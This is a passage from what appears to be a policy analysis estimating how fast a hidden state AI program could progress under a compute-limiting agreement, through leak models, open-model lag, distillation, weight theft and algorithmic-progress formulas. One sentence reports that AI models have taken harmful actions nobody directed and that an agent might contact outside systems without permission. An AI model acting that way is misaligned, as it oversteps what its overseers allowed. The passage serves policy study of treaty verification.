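|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The PRISM count is the NSA's entire staff, but far fewer people knew about the program. If 1,000 did, p would be 123 in a million. An assessor therefore has to use the low rate when counting everyone on the payroll, and something closer to the high rate when counting only the people who know what the project is for.

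| People counted | Five years, p = 4 per million | Ten years, p = 4 per million | Five years, p = 245 per million | Ten years, p = 245 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 22% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 8% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 33% | over 99% | over 99% |

Counting all 2,000 staff at the low rate gives the running case an 8 percent chance of exposure over ten years, while counting only 200 insiders at the high rate gives 39 percent. Both are defensible readings of the same three cases.

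How well do those cases fit a covert AI program? Foreign intelligence services were not searching for the FBI's bad hair analysis, and Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders altogether. An assessor can add it as a separate yearly rate q:

P = 1 − exp(−(pN + q)t)

If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of finding the program each year, the ten-year risk of exposure with a staff of 2,000 at the low p rises from 8 to 44 percent. Most of that risk comes from outsiders, so cutting staff reduces it only a little.

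Other differences point the opposite way. Grimes could use only secrets that had come out. He acknowledges that this may make p too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than compensate. The leakers he studied also lived in a country with a free press. Staff who live with their families in a closed town may be much less likely to talk.

A leak also doesn't always expose a secret, although the formula assumes it does. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but a whistleblower didn't draw attention to it until 1972. Frederic Whitehurst wrote his superiors hundreds of letters about the FBI's tests, which they ignored. A foreign government might likewise dismiss a technician's story, or believe it and keep quiet to protect the source.

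Each case also contributes only one exposure, which would leave p uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred even if the formula were exactly right. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts. The formula is more useful for comparing program designs. Under the formula, halving the number of people who know lowers the risk of exposure as much as halving the program's length.

### Whether AI agents can replace the researchers

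AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software, could reduce the need for recruits. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

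If code were all that research required, 22 people could now do what 1,000 did in 2024. It isn't, and the saving depends on the share of the work that agents speed up. If that share is f, the fraction of the old staff still needed is

(1 − f) + f ÷ 45

A project that needed 1,000 people would need 511 if AI made half of its work 45 times as fast, and 218 if AI did the same for 80 percent of it. These estimates are optimistic, because 45 times as much code may not mean 45 times as much useful work, and the 45-fold figure comes from a company that is selling shares and so has a reason to exaggerate.

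Anthropic's hiring suggests caution about assuming that agents can replace researchers. Its staff grew more than fivefold while agents took over most of its coding. Growing companies hire for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that researchers are irreplaceable, but a company with some of the best agents in the world still wanted more people. The commentator thezvi's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* is that the company's core plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The company probably wouldn't present this as a goal if agents could already run the research alone. Scher also describes humans as still important in the process, but expects the balance to shift substantially within several years.

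The need to run experiments may slow AI agents as much as it slows people. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half the algorithmic advances in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Agents could work through many ideas that need so little computing power. But some of the most important advances show their value only at large scale, where agents would have to wait for chips as people do. Running the agents also takes up chips.

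A hidden program also needs its own copy of a capable model, because a company providing one as a service could scan the program's requests for forbidden research. Scher therefore favors limiting the spread of models that can do AI research, but doubts that corporate security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing one.

AI agents don't defect, claim rewards or have relatives abroad, but one that contacted an outside system without permission could expose the program as surely as a defector. The first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have taken harmful actions nobody directed, according to Mint. Agents also can't guard a gate or replace a dead chip, so if they took over the work of all 200 researchers in the lean version of the running case, 1,000 technicians and guards would remain. At the low rate, the ten-year chance of a leak would then fall only from 4.7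 to 3.9 percent. The drop would be larger if only the researchers knew what the buildings were for.

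## What a hidden program can take from open research and open models

A hidden team can build on others' work by reading papers, downloading open-weight models, training on the outputs of commercial models or stealing the models themselves, while sharing none of its own work. How much this helps depends on what the visible developers publish and whether they are still making progress.

### Papers and code

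Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them, a problem similar to the one a hidden program would face. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, so a team that already knows which ideas work could in principle skip much of that computation. But the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can read the same papers as everyone else, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final runs.

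Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to reproduce it. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, that scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread similarly. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, and several other developers had their own within months.

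A hidden program that reads about a rival's method still has to train its own model. Even if it learned the whole method on the day of release, training might take three months, and the frontier would advance in that time if it were open rather than frozen.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, partly because the leaders copy from smaller companies too. That reason doesn't apply to a covert program, because the leaders can't copy discoveries it keeps secret.

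### Open-weight models as a starting point

Downloading a model saves a program the computation needed to train it, which matters more to a smaller program. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A program with 300 H100e would need 19 months to repeat that training, and a single hidden site with 10,000 would need 17 days. The program in the running case could do it in about eight hours if all 500,000 of its H100e worked together.

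So a large hidden program gains little computing time from open models but much more from the research behind them. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI that took perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, nearly ninety times as much as Kimi K2.5. That figure is speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Even so, a team that tried to repeat Kimi K2.5 without Moonshot's data and methods could easily waste far more than eight hours.

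A program can also improve a downloaded model without repeating the main training. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, meaning further training after the main run, on the same base model. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Chinese developers usually catch up this way, with DeepSeek releasing a strong base model and the others closing the remaining gap through post-training. The running case would exceed the MIRI draft's limit on post-training in under nine minutes.

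A downloaded model alone can't take the program past the permitted frontier, and the supply of new ones depends on whether companies keep releasing them. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from its commitment to openness. A government could forbid new releases, but it couldn't recall the copies that people already have.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts identified the best open-weight model available, then found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

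That rule is generous to open models. The analysts recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If they had required a higher central score, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

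Kimi K2.6 is an example of why the choice of rule matters so much. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older.

The results for cyberattacks are similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months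 older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has run fewer network tests. It also didn't tune the open models for best performance, so it may slightly underrate them. AISI warns that the result is no basis for predicting whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest they had not done so by autumn. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the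 target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI (2026), general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
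| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, photos of furniture assembly | best available, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected. CAISI chose its nine tests before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have practised on. On a widely published set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On an unpublished programming test, they scored 44 and 60. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests generally understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies,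 whose copies may perform worse.

An assessor should therefore assume that open models trail the best released closed models by four to eight months, with the upper half of that range more likely. While open releases continue, a hidden program need not be further behind than this, even if its own research fails completely, though developers may have stronger models they haven't released. If an agreement froze development and the leading models stayed closed, the program would still have to close that gap through its own research before it could pass the permitted frontier.

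### Training on a commercial model's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could shorten the program's lag further. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the computation needed for broadly similar ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used.

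Smaller models also reproduce less of the teacher model's ability. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller ones, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and the version with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. By comparison,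 DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distill R1.

Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its account records can show what they asked for but not how they used the answers. It accuses them of breaking its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions, but acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Evidence from outside Anthropic is weaker still. Some analysts compare the words that different models overuse, and by that measure DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Others have suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

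The accounts themselves could expose a covert program, since Anthropic noticed thousands of them. The program could avoid that risk by using an open-weight model as the teacher. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so 500,000 H100e could generate 100 billion tokens from a model of R1's size in about five minutes, even at 5 percent of the chips' full speed. But the teacher would be four to eight months behind the frontier.

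A customer also sees only the answers that the seller's safeguards allow. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at cyberattacks. That would make sense if Moonshot distilled public versions of American models, which block many requests for help with cyberattacks. Sellers can also keep their best model private, so that outsiders can't distill it.

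### Stealing a model or its secrets

A state that steals a frontier model's weights eliminates its lag, at least for a while, and company security may be too weak to stop it. The weights of a model with 2.9 trillion parameters take up 5.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The state can then run the model without accounts or safeguards, use it for AI research, and distill from it without limit. It can also see the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word, which are more useful for training a smaller model than finished text is.

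Having a stolen model's parameters isn't enough to train its successor. The program would also need the training code, the data and the records of failed experiments, which are spread across many systems and many people's memories. While the frontier advances, a stolen model becomes outdated, so the program has to steal again every few months to keep up, risking discovery each time. After a freeze, one theft is enough to bring the program level with the permitted frontier, and any further progress puts it ahead.

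### What went into DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that came close to the frontier with few chips, so it could be taken as a model for a covert program. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* puts R1 four months after the o1 preview, whereas open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

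Much of what DeepSeek used was public. Researchers at Google and OpenAI had developed the transformer, language models based on it and the rules for choosing a model's size. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but the model's release showed that training a model to reason at length would improve its performance.

DeepSeek's own research added at least two important methods. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of the text a model has already read, so chips need less memory to process long texts. Group relative policy optimization has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Reinforcement learning then takes less computation because it doesn't need a second large model to judge the attempts.

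Chips mattered too, though the final training run was modest. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand H100e could do in 97 days. That figure excludes earlier experiments. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used 150,000 exchanges with Anthropic's models for distillation, which is too few to account for much unless DeepSeek chose them very well. DeepSeek may also have drawn on other companies' models.

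Nobody can divide the tenfold saving among these sources, because nobody has retrained R1 with one of them removed. Four months of ordinary algorithmic progress would explain a factor of about 1.4. The rest has to come from DeepSeek's methods, distillation and errors in the guess about o1. A covert program could copy the public part and, now that DeepSeek has published them, the two methods, but it would not have the team that found them.

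Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also mentions that Kimi K3's developer is among those accused of distillation and that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Evidence that an openly operating company caught up by these means shows little about a covert program, which can't recruit from its rivals or buy access to their models under its own name.

### What spreads poorly

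In AI 2040, the AI Futures Project expects new model designs and better optimization methods (the rules for adjusting parameters during training) to spread easily, because a few pages can describe them. It expects much less spread of large collections of training environments, software tuned to particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale.

A training environment is a practice task with an automatic way to score attempts, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Reinforcement learning needs many environments, and developers must check each one because a model will exploit flaws in the scoring. Epoch AI thinks distillation can't replace this work, so developers still need their own environments and large-scale training. A hidden program could write environments with the help of AI agents, but buying them would mean dealing with suppliers who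 know what the environments are for.

Engineering experience is harder to write down. A published recipe is usually written for one kind of chip in one building, but the program in the running case has mixed chips at fifty sites. Its engineers would have to rework the recipe and find the new faults themselves. Unpublished methods are a separate problem. The RoseTTAFold team knew roughly what AlphaFold 2 did, but their model still scored 10 points lower.

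Small programs gain least from methods that work well only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, saves proportionally more computation as training runs grow. One defender of AI 2040 estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but doesn't show how they got that figure. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have worked out half the advances in two leading models on fewer than eight H100s. The two estimates could both be true, since a method found on eight chips may still need a huge run to be worth much. The running case could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, which is large enough for it to use most of the methods that work at today's scale.

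### Three policies on publication

Governments could let publication continue, restrict research, or require developers to share their research with one another. The table compares these policies over three years, using invented but plausible rates. As before, open algorithms improve threefold a year without intervention, and the hidden team working alone manages half that pace. Published work reaches the team after six months. Under restriction, visible research stops. Under required sharing, an agreement slows algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, and the hidden team sees everything immediately.

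| Policy | Visible developers' gain in efficiency | Hidden program's gain, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Publication continues | 27-fold | 16-fold |
| Research restricted | none | 5-fold |
| Sharing required | 3.4-fold | 5-fold |

If publication continues, the hidden program ends up six months behind in algorithms by reading published research, instead of the year and a half it would lag alone. This estimate is probably too favourable to the program, because it assumes that six months is enough to absorb even the knowledge that spreads poorly.

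If the agreement restricts research, the covert program has no new outside work to read, but its algorithms still end up five times as efficient as those the agreement permits. The assumed half pace may be too high, since the team would have only its own ideas. If the agreement instead requires sharing, the program could add its own discoveries to everyone else's. Its gain would be 18-fold if none of them overlapped.

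These policies also differ in who can learn new methods. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories but published nothing, a third country's hidden program would learn little. Both governments would know every new method, and either could use it in secret. These two governments are also the best able to hide a large number of chips.

### More chips or better algorithms

The AI Futures Project recommends full transparency of research and accepts that hidden programs will get the algorithms, so its plan tries to make most progress come from larger training runs. In the AI 2040 scenario, visible developers have about 100 million H100e for research in 2029, 200 times as much computing power as the hidden program in the running case. If they double their chips, the ratio rises to 400 and the hidden program is no stronger than before. If they instead publish an algorithm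 that is twice as efficient, the ratio stays at 200 and the hidden program's effective compute doubles.

Under the plan, transparency also lets governments see dangerous research early and agree to ban it, and lets outsiders check developers' safety claims. Companies would have less reason to race for a new kind of algorithm if they couldn't keep it to themselves.

Critics object that one discovery could undo all this. Suppose a researcher published a method that cut the computation needed a hundredfold. The running case would then have the equivalent of 50 million of today's H100e, and a cluster of 16, too small to need registration under MIRI's draft, could do what 1,600 do today. The AI Futures Project concedes that a new paradigm would go straight to any covert projects and that nobody could reverse this. The critics point out that the transformer spread because Google published it, and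 they would rather treat AI research like nuclear weapons design, with security clearances and penalties for passing on results.

Defenders reply that the plan does slow algorithmic research, and that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy by one country could also push its rivals to spend more on their own research. The disagreement is mostly about how likely a small team is to find a much more efficient method. If most future gains depend on scale, openness adds little risk, because a hidden program can't use what it reads without more chips. If a small team could make such a breakthrough, any published paper might help a hidden program do it, and monitoring large data centers would not undo that help.

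Another proposal reverses the plan by restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms keep improving, though more slowly. Fewer chips would slow research everywhere, since experiments need them, but would also make a hidden stock of a given size more important. If the world had 20 million H100e in 2029 instead of 200 million, and half were again used for research, visible developers would have only 20 times the computing power of the hidden program in the running case.

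## From hidden compute to years of delay

A program with 1/200 of the visible developers' chips is less than 200 times slower, because better algorithms gradually make up for missing chips. Its delay can mean how many years ago the open frontier was at the program's current level, or how many more years the program needs to reach a fixed capability, such as the level at which an agreement froze development. In the running case, these two figures differ by about three years.

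### Time to a fixed capability

In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a model takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If algorithms improve threefold a year, training it in 2024 takes only about 1,000. A developer with a tenth of the chips can therefore train the same model about two years later.

The general case needs three numbers. R is the number of chips the visible developers have for each chip in the hidden program. The dispersal efficiency factor, e, allows for the loss from scattered sites. The yearly gain from better algorithms is g. At the start, the program has e/R of the visible developers' effective compute, and this grows g-fold each year. It reaches their starting level when

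(e/R) × g^t = 1

which gives, with ln for the natural logarithm,

t = ln(R/e) ÷ ln(g)

In the running case, visible developers have 100 million H100e for research and the program has 500,000, so R is 200. If e is 0.5, which is between the middle and low estimates for fifty sites, the program starts with a 400-fold disadvantage (200 / 0.5).

| Yearly algorithmic gain (g) | Years until the program can match the starting frontier |
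|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 1.5 |

The target is a training run of 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP, which a hundred million H100e would perform in 100 days. That is about 850 times the largest run known in mid-2025. The hidden program could match that 2025 run in 47 days without any algorithmic progress, so its shortage of chips would do almost nothing to protect an agreement that froze the frontier at the 2025 level.

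The times in the table cover only the wait before the training run, which takes another 100 days. Starting sooner and training longer helps only a little. A year-long run does 3.65 times as much computation, which shortens the wait by 14 months at g = 3 but makes the run nearly nine months longer. At g = 6, the longer run takes up all the time saved by starting sooner.

The formula's most important assumption is that the hidden program gets the full algorithmic gain. Whether it does depends largely on what visible developers publish. The next table uses the invented rates from the comparison of publication policies.

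| Policy | Program's yearly gain | Years to match the starting frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Publication continues and reaches the program after six months | 3 | 6.0 |
| Visible research stops and the program works alone at half pace | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| Sharing is required and the program's own discoveries don't overlap with shared ones | 2.6 | 6.3 |

The formula also assumes that no chips fail. If the program loses 9 percent of its chips a year without replacing them, the wait grows from 5.5 years to 6.0, and at 17 percent it grows to 6.6. Failures add more delay when research is slower. At half the pace, a 9 percent annual loss extends the wait from 10.9 years to 13.

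A third assumption may make the program look slower than it is. R = 200 compares all research chips, but visible developers use most of theirs for experiments. Suppose they put a tenth into their largest run, while the hidden program stops its other work for 100 days and uses every chip it has. The gap between the two runs is then 20-fold, and the program needs 3.4 years at g = 3. Companies with customers and rivals have to do research and train large models at the same time, but the hidden program can do research for years and train one large model at the end.

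### The lag behind a moving frontier

If visible developers keep going, they advance through better algorithms and larger training runs together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If h is that growth, the lag is

calendar lag = ln(R/e) ÷ [ln(g) + ln(h)]

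With g at 3 and h at 4.1, the hidden program starts 2.4 years behind the open frontier. It needs 5.5 years to reach the level the frontier had at the start, because it can advance only by improving its algorithms, while the visible developers reached that level by also adding chips.

The lag grows by nearly seven months a year while the frontier keeps moving. After 5.5 years, the program is 5.5 years behind, because it has only just reached the frontier's starting level.

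The gap between American and Chinese developers is a rough check on the formula. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and the lead in capability at about seven months. For a tenfold advantage, the formula predicts a lead of 11 months at g = 3 and just under nine at g = 6. Distillation, published research or faster algorithmic progress may explain why the actual lead is shorter. The check can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

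A frozen frontier would stay ahead for longer than those seven months. For a developer with a tenth of the chips and no prospect of more, the fixed-capability formula gives 2.1 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 6.

The table below applies the two formulas to the three baselines. For the state working openly, it includes a version with 10 million H100e for research, about what a country with a tenth of the world's chips would have.

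| Baseline | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Same state, same 500,000 H100e at one open site | 0.6 years to match | 0.4 years to match |
| Same state, 10 million H100e in the open | 3.4 years to match | 2.1 years to match |
| Open frontier, still moving | 2.4 years behind, and falling further back | 1.9 years behind, and falling further back |
| Permitted frontier, frozen at what 100 million H100e can train | 5.5 years to match | 3.3 years to match |

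The first two rows show that most of a large state's covert delay comes from having to leave most of its chips out of the program. Scattering the chips adds about seven months at g = 3, and leaving most of the state's chips out adds almost three years more.

### Where the yearly rates come from

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which other researchers usually round to three. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold, so the delay in the running case could be anywhere from 3.2 to 10.3 years.

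Other measurements in the same paper are close to this. For image recognition, the computation needed halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. A third estimate uses the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The result depended strongly on the score chosen.

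Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress with a different method. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then assumed

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much capability extra computation brings and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly saving in computation:

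e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and not the efficiency factor.)

The estimate of six is sensitive to small changes in k, which is in the exponent. Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models give yearly gains of five and four, but the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20. Ho and his co-authors distrust the last figure but found no good reason to drop it, so their full range is 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to nine. A yearly gain of 16 is close to the LLaMA 3.1 figure, and 60 is slightly above the top of the full range.

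The older and newer estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, while the benchmark scale measures how well they solve problems, an ability that also improves when developers train a finished model further. The estimates also cover different periods. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024, several months before the first reasoning models appeared. But their test for such accelerations isn't very reliable, since it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

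The program's 400-fold disadvantage equals 1.0 unit on the capability scale (k × ln(400)). GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, so the shortage of usable chips would reduce the program's capability by about as much as OpenAI added between March 2023 and August 2025.

### Gains that need scale

All these rates are based on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by undoing past improvements one at a time in small models and measuring how much extra computation the older method needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and the combined saving from all the improvements they tested was less than 90 percent.

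The large gains came from two changes whose benefit grew with the size of the run. The first was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. In the experiments, transformers needed about an eighth of an LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 models gives a 352-fold reduction in computation. The second was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text, which reduced the computation needed 3.7-fold at that scale.

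| Size of training run | Estimated total gain, 2012 to 2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain. That is close to the 90 percent of progress that a defender of AI 2040 said depends on scale.

A hidden program with 500,000 H100e isn't small in this sense, because at half efficiency it can complete a run of about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about 65,000 times larger than the run in the second row of the table. It would mainly miss new methods that pay off only in the visible developers' much larger runs. If gains keep growing with scale at the rate the table implies, a run 400 times smaller gets about a ninth of the total gain over 11 years. That would lower g from 3 to about 2.5 and lengthen the wait from 5.5 to 6.5 years.

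A greater risk for the program is that no discovery as important as the transformer will come along. Without the transformer, the 3,360-fold gain shrinks to about 9.5-fold. Even if all of that came in the six years after 2017, it would be less than 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the running case takes 16 years. Measuring progress against an old method can also be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of modern models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. The growth comes entirely from larger runs, so a program with a fixed stock of chips would not get it.

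This evidence is clearly limited, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the measured slope would change it a lot. The experiments also left out better training data, reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have driven much of the progress since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though such models cost more to run.

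### Chips for experiments and for AI agents

A shortage of chips slows the discovery of new methods as well as training. If a method's benefit appears only at large scale, a team limited to small experiments may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on computing power to make such methods harder to find.

How much this slows a hidden program depends on how strongly research speed responds to computing power. Assuming that a program with a 200th of the chips does research at half the open pace implies that doubling the chips speeds up research by only about 10 percent. If doubling them sped it up by 20 percent, the program's own research would run at a quarter of the open pace and the running case would take 22 years. But if developers really can work out half of all advances on fewer than eight H100s, the program could test many ideas with almost none of its computing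 power. The slowdown also affects only the methods the program has to discover for itself, not those it can read about.

AI agents can take over much of the staff's work, but they compete with experiments for the same chips. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, one H100e running at 5 percent of full speed produces about 250 tokens a second, enough for five agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A fifth of the hidden chips could then run half a million agents. That would leave 400,000 chips for experiments, less than one per agent, so the agents would propose far more experiments than the program could run.

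Even if the hidden program matched the visible developers' model, it could run only a 200th as many copies. If the next advance depends on many copies doing research in parallel, the program would fall behind again.

The formula could still overestimate the program's delay if AI automates some of the research. Scher and Thiergart point out that algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may learn to do fairly early. In that case, g would rise over time. A program that would need years to match the frontier at a constant g could get there sooner once its own models could speed up the work.

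### The AI 2040 estimate

The most detailed public estimate of a covert program's progress is in AI 2040, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its supplement on covert projects considers a case where China starts moving chips a year before a deal, and both the Chinese effort and American enforcement are competent. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence.

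The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before subtracting any chips that inspectors later find. The AI Futures Project assumes about 500,000 in the branch of the scenario that follows a covert project. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent untraced. The table converts all of these figures using the scenario's total of 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

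| Figure | Share of world total | H100e | Years to match at g = 3 | Years to match at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Median before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Untraced chips | 1.5% | 3 million | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The figures are more consistent than they first appear. The 1.5 million chips and the 1.5 percent are different quantities, since 1.5 percent of 200 million is 3 million. Alexander writes that "at least" 98.5 percent of China's chips would be open to American audits, so his 1.5 percent looks like the top of the 0.1 to 1.4 percent range, rounded up, rather than a best guess. The shares would be smaller if the deal began later, when the world had more chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments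 could require owners to declare, but the remaining 1 percent is not an estimate of diversion because it includes every small lawful cluster.

Alexander also reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a covert project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. One critic worked out that, in the branch with 500,000 H100e, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and the covert project matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. Without a deal, open developers would have reached superintelligence in 2031. The critic asked why the covert project needs more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when the plan makes nearly every algorithmic insight public.

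The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a main driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. The formula shows how far that explanation goes. A year of open development would have multiplied effective compute by about 12 (threefold from algorithms and 4.1-fold from larger runs). Adding that to the program's 400-fold disadvantage gives

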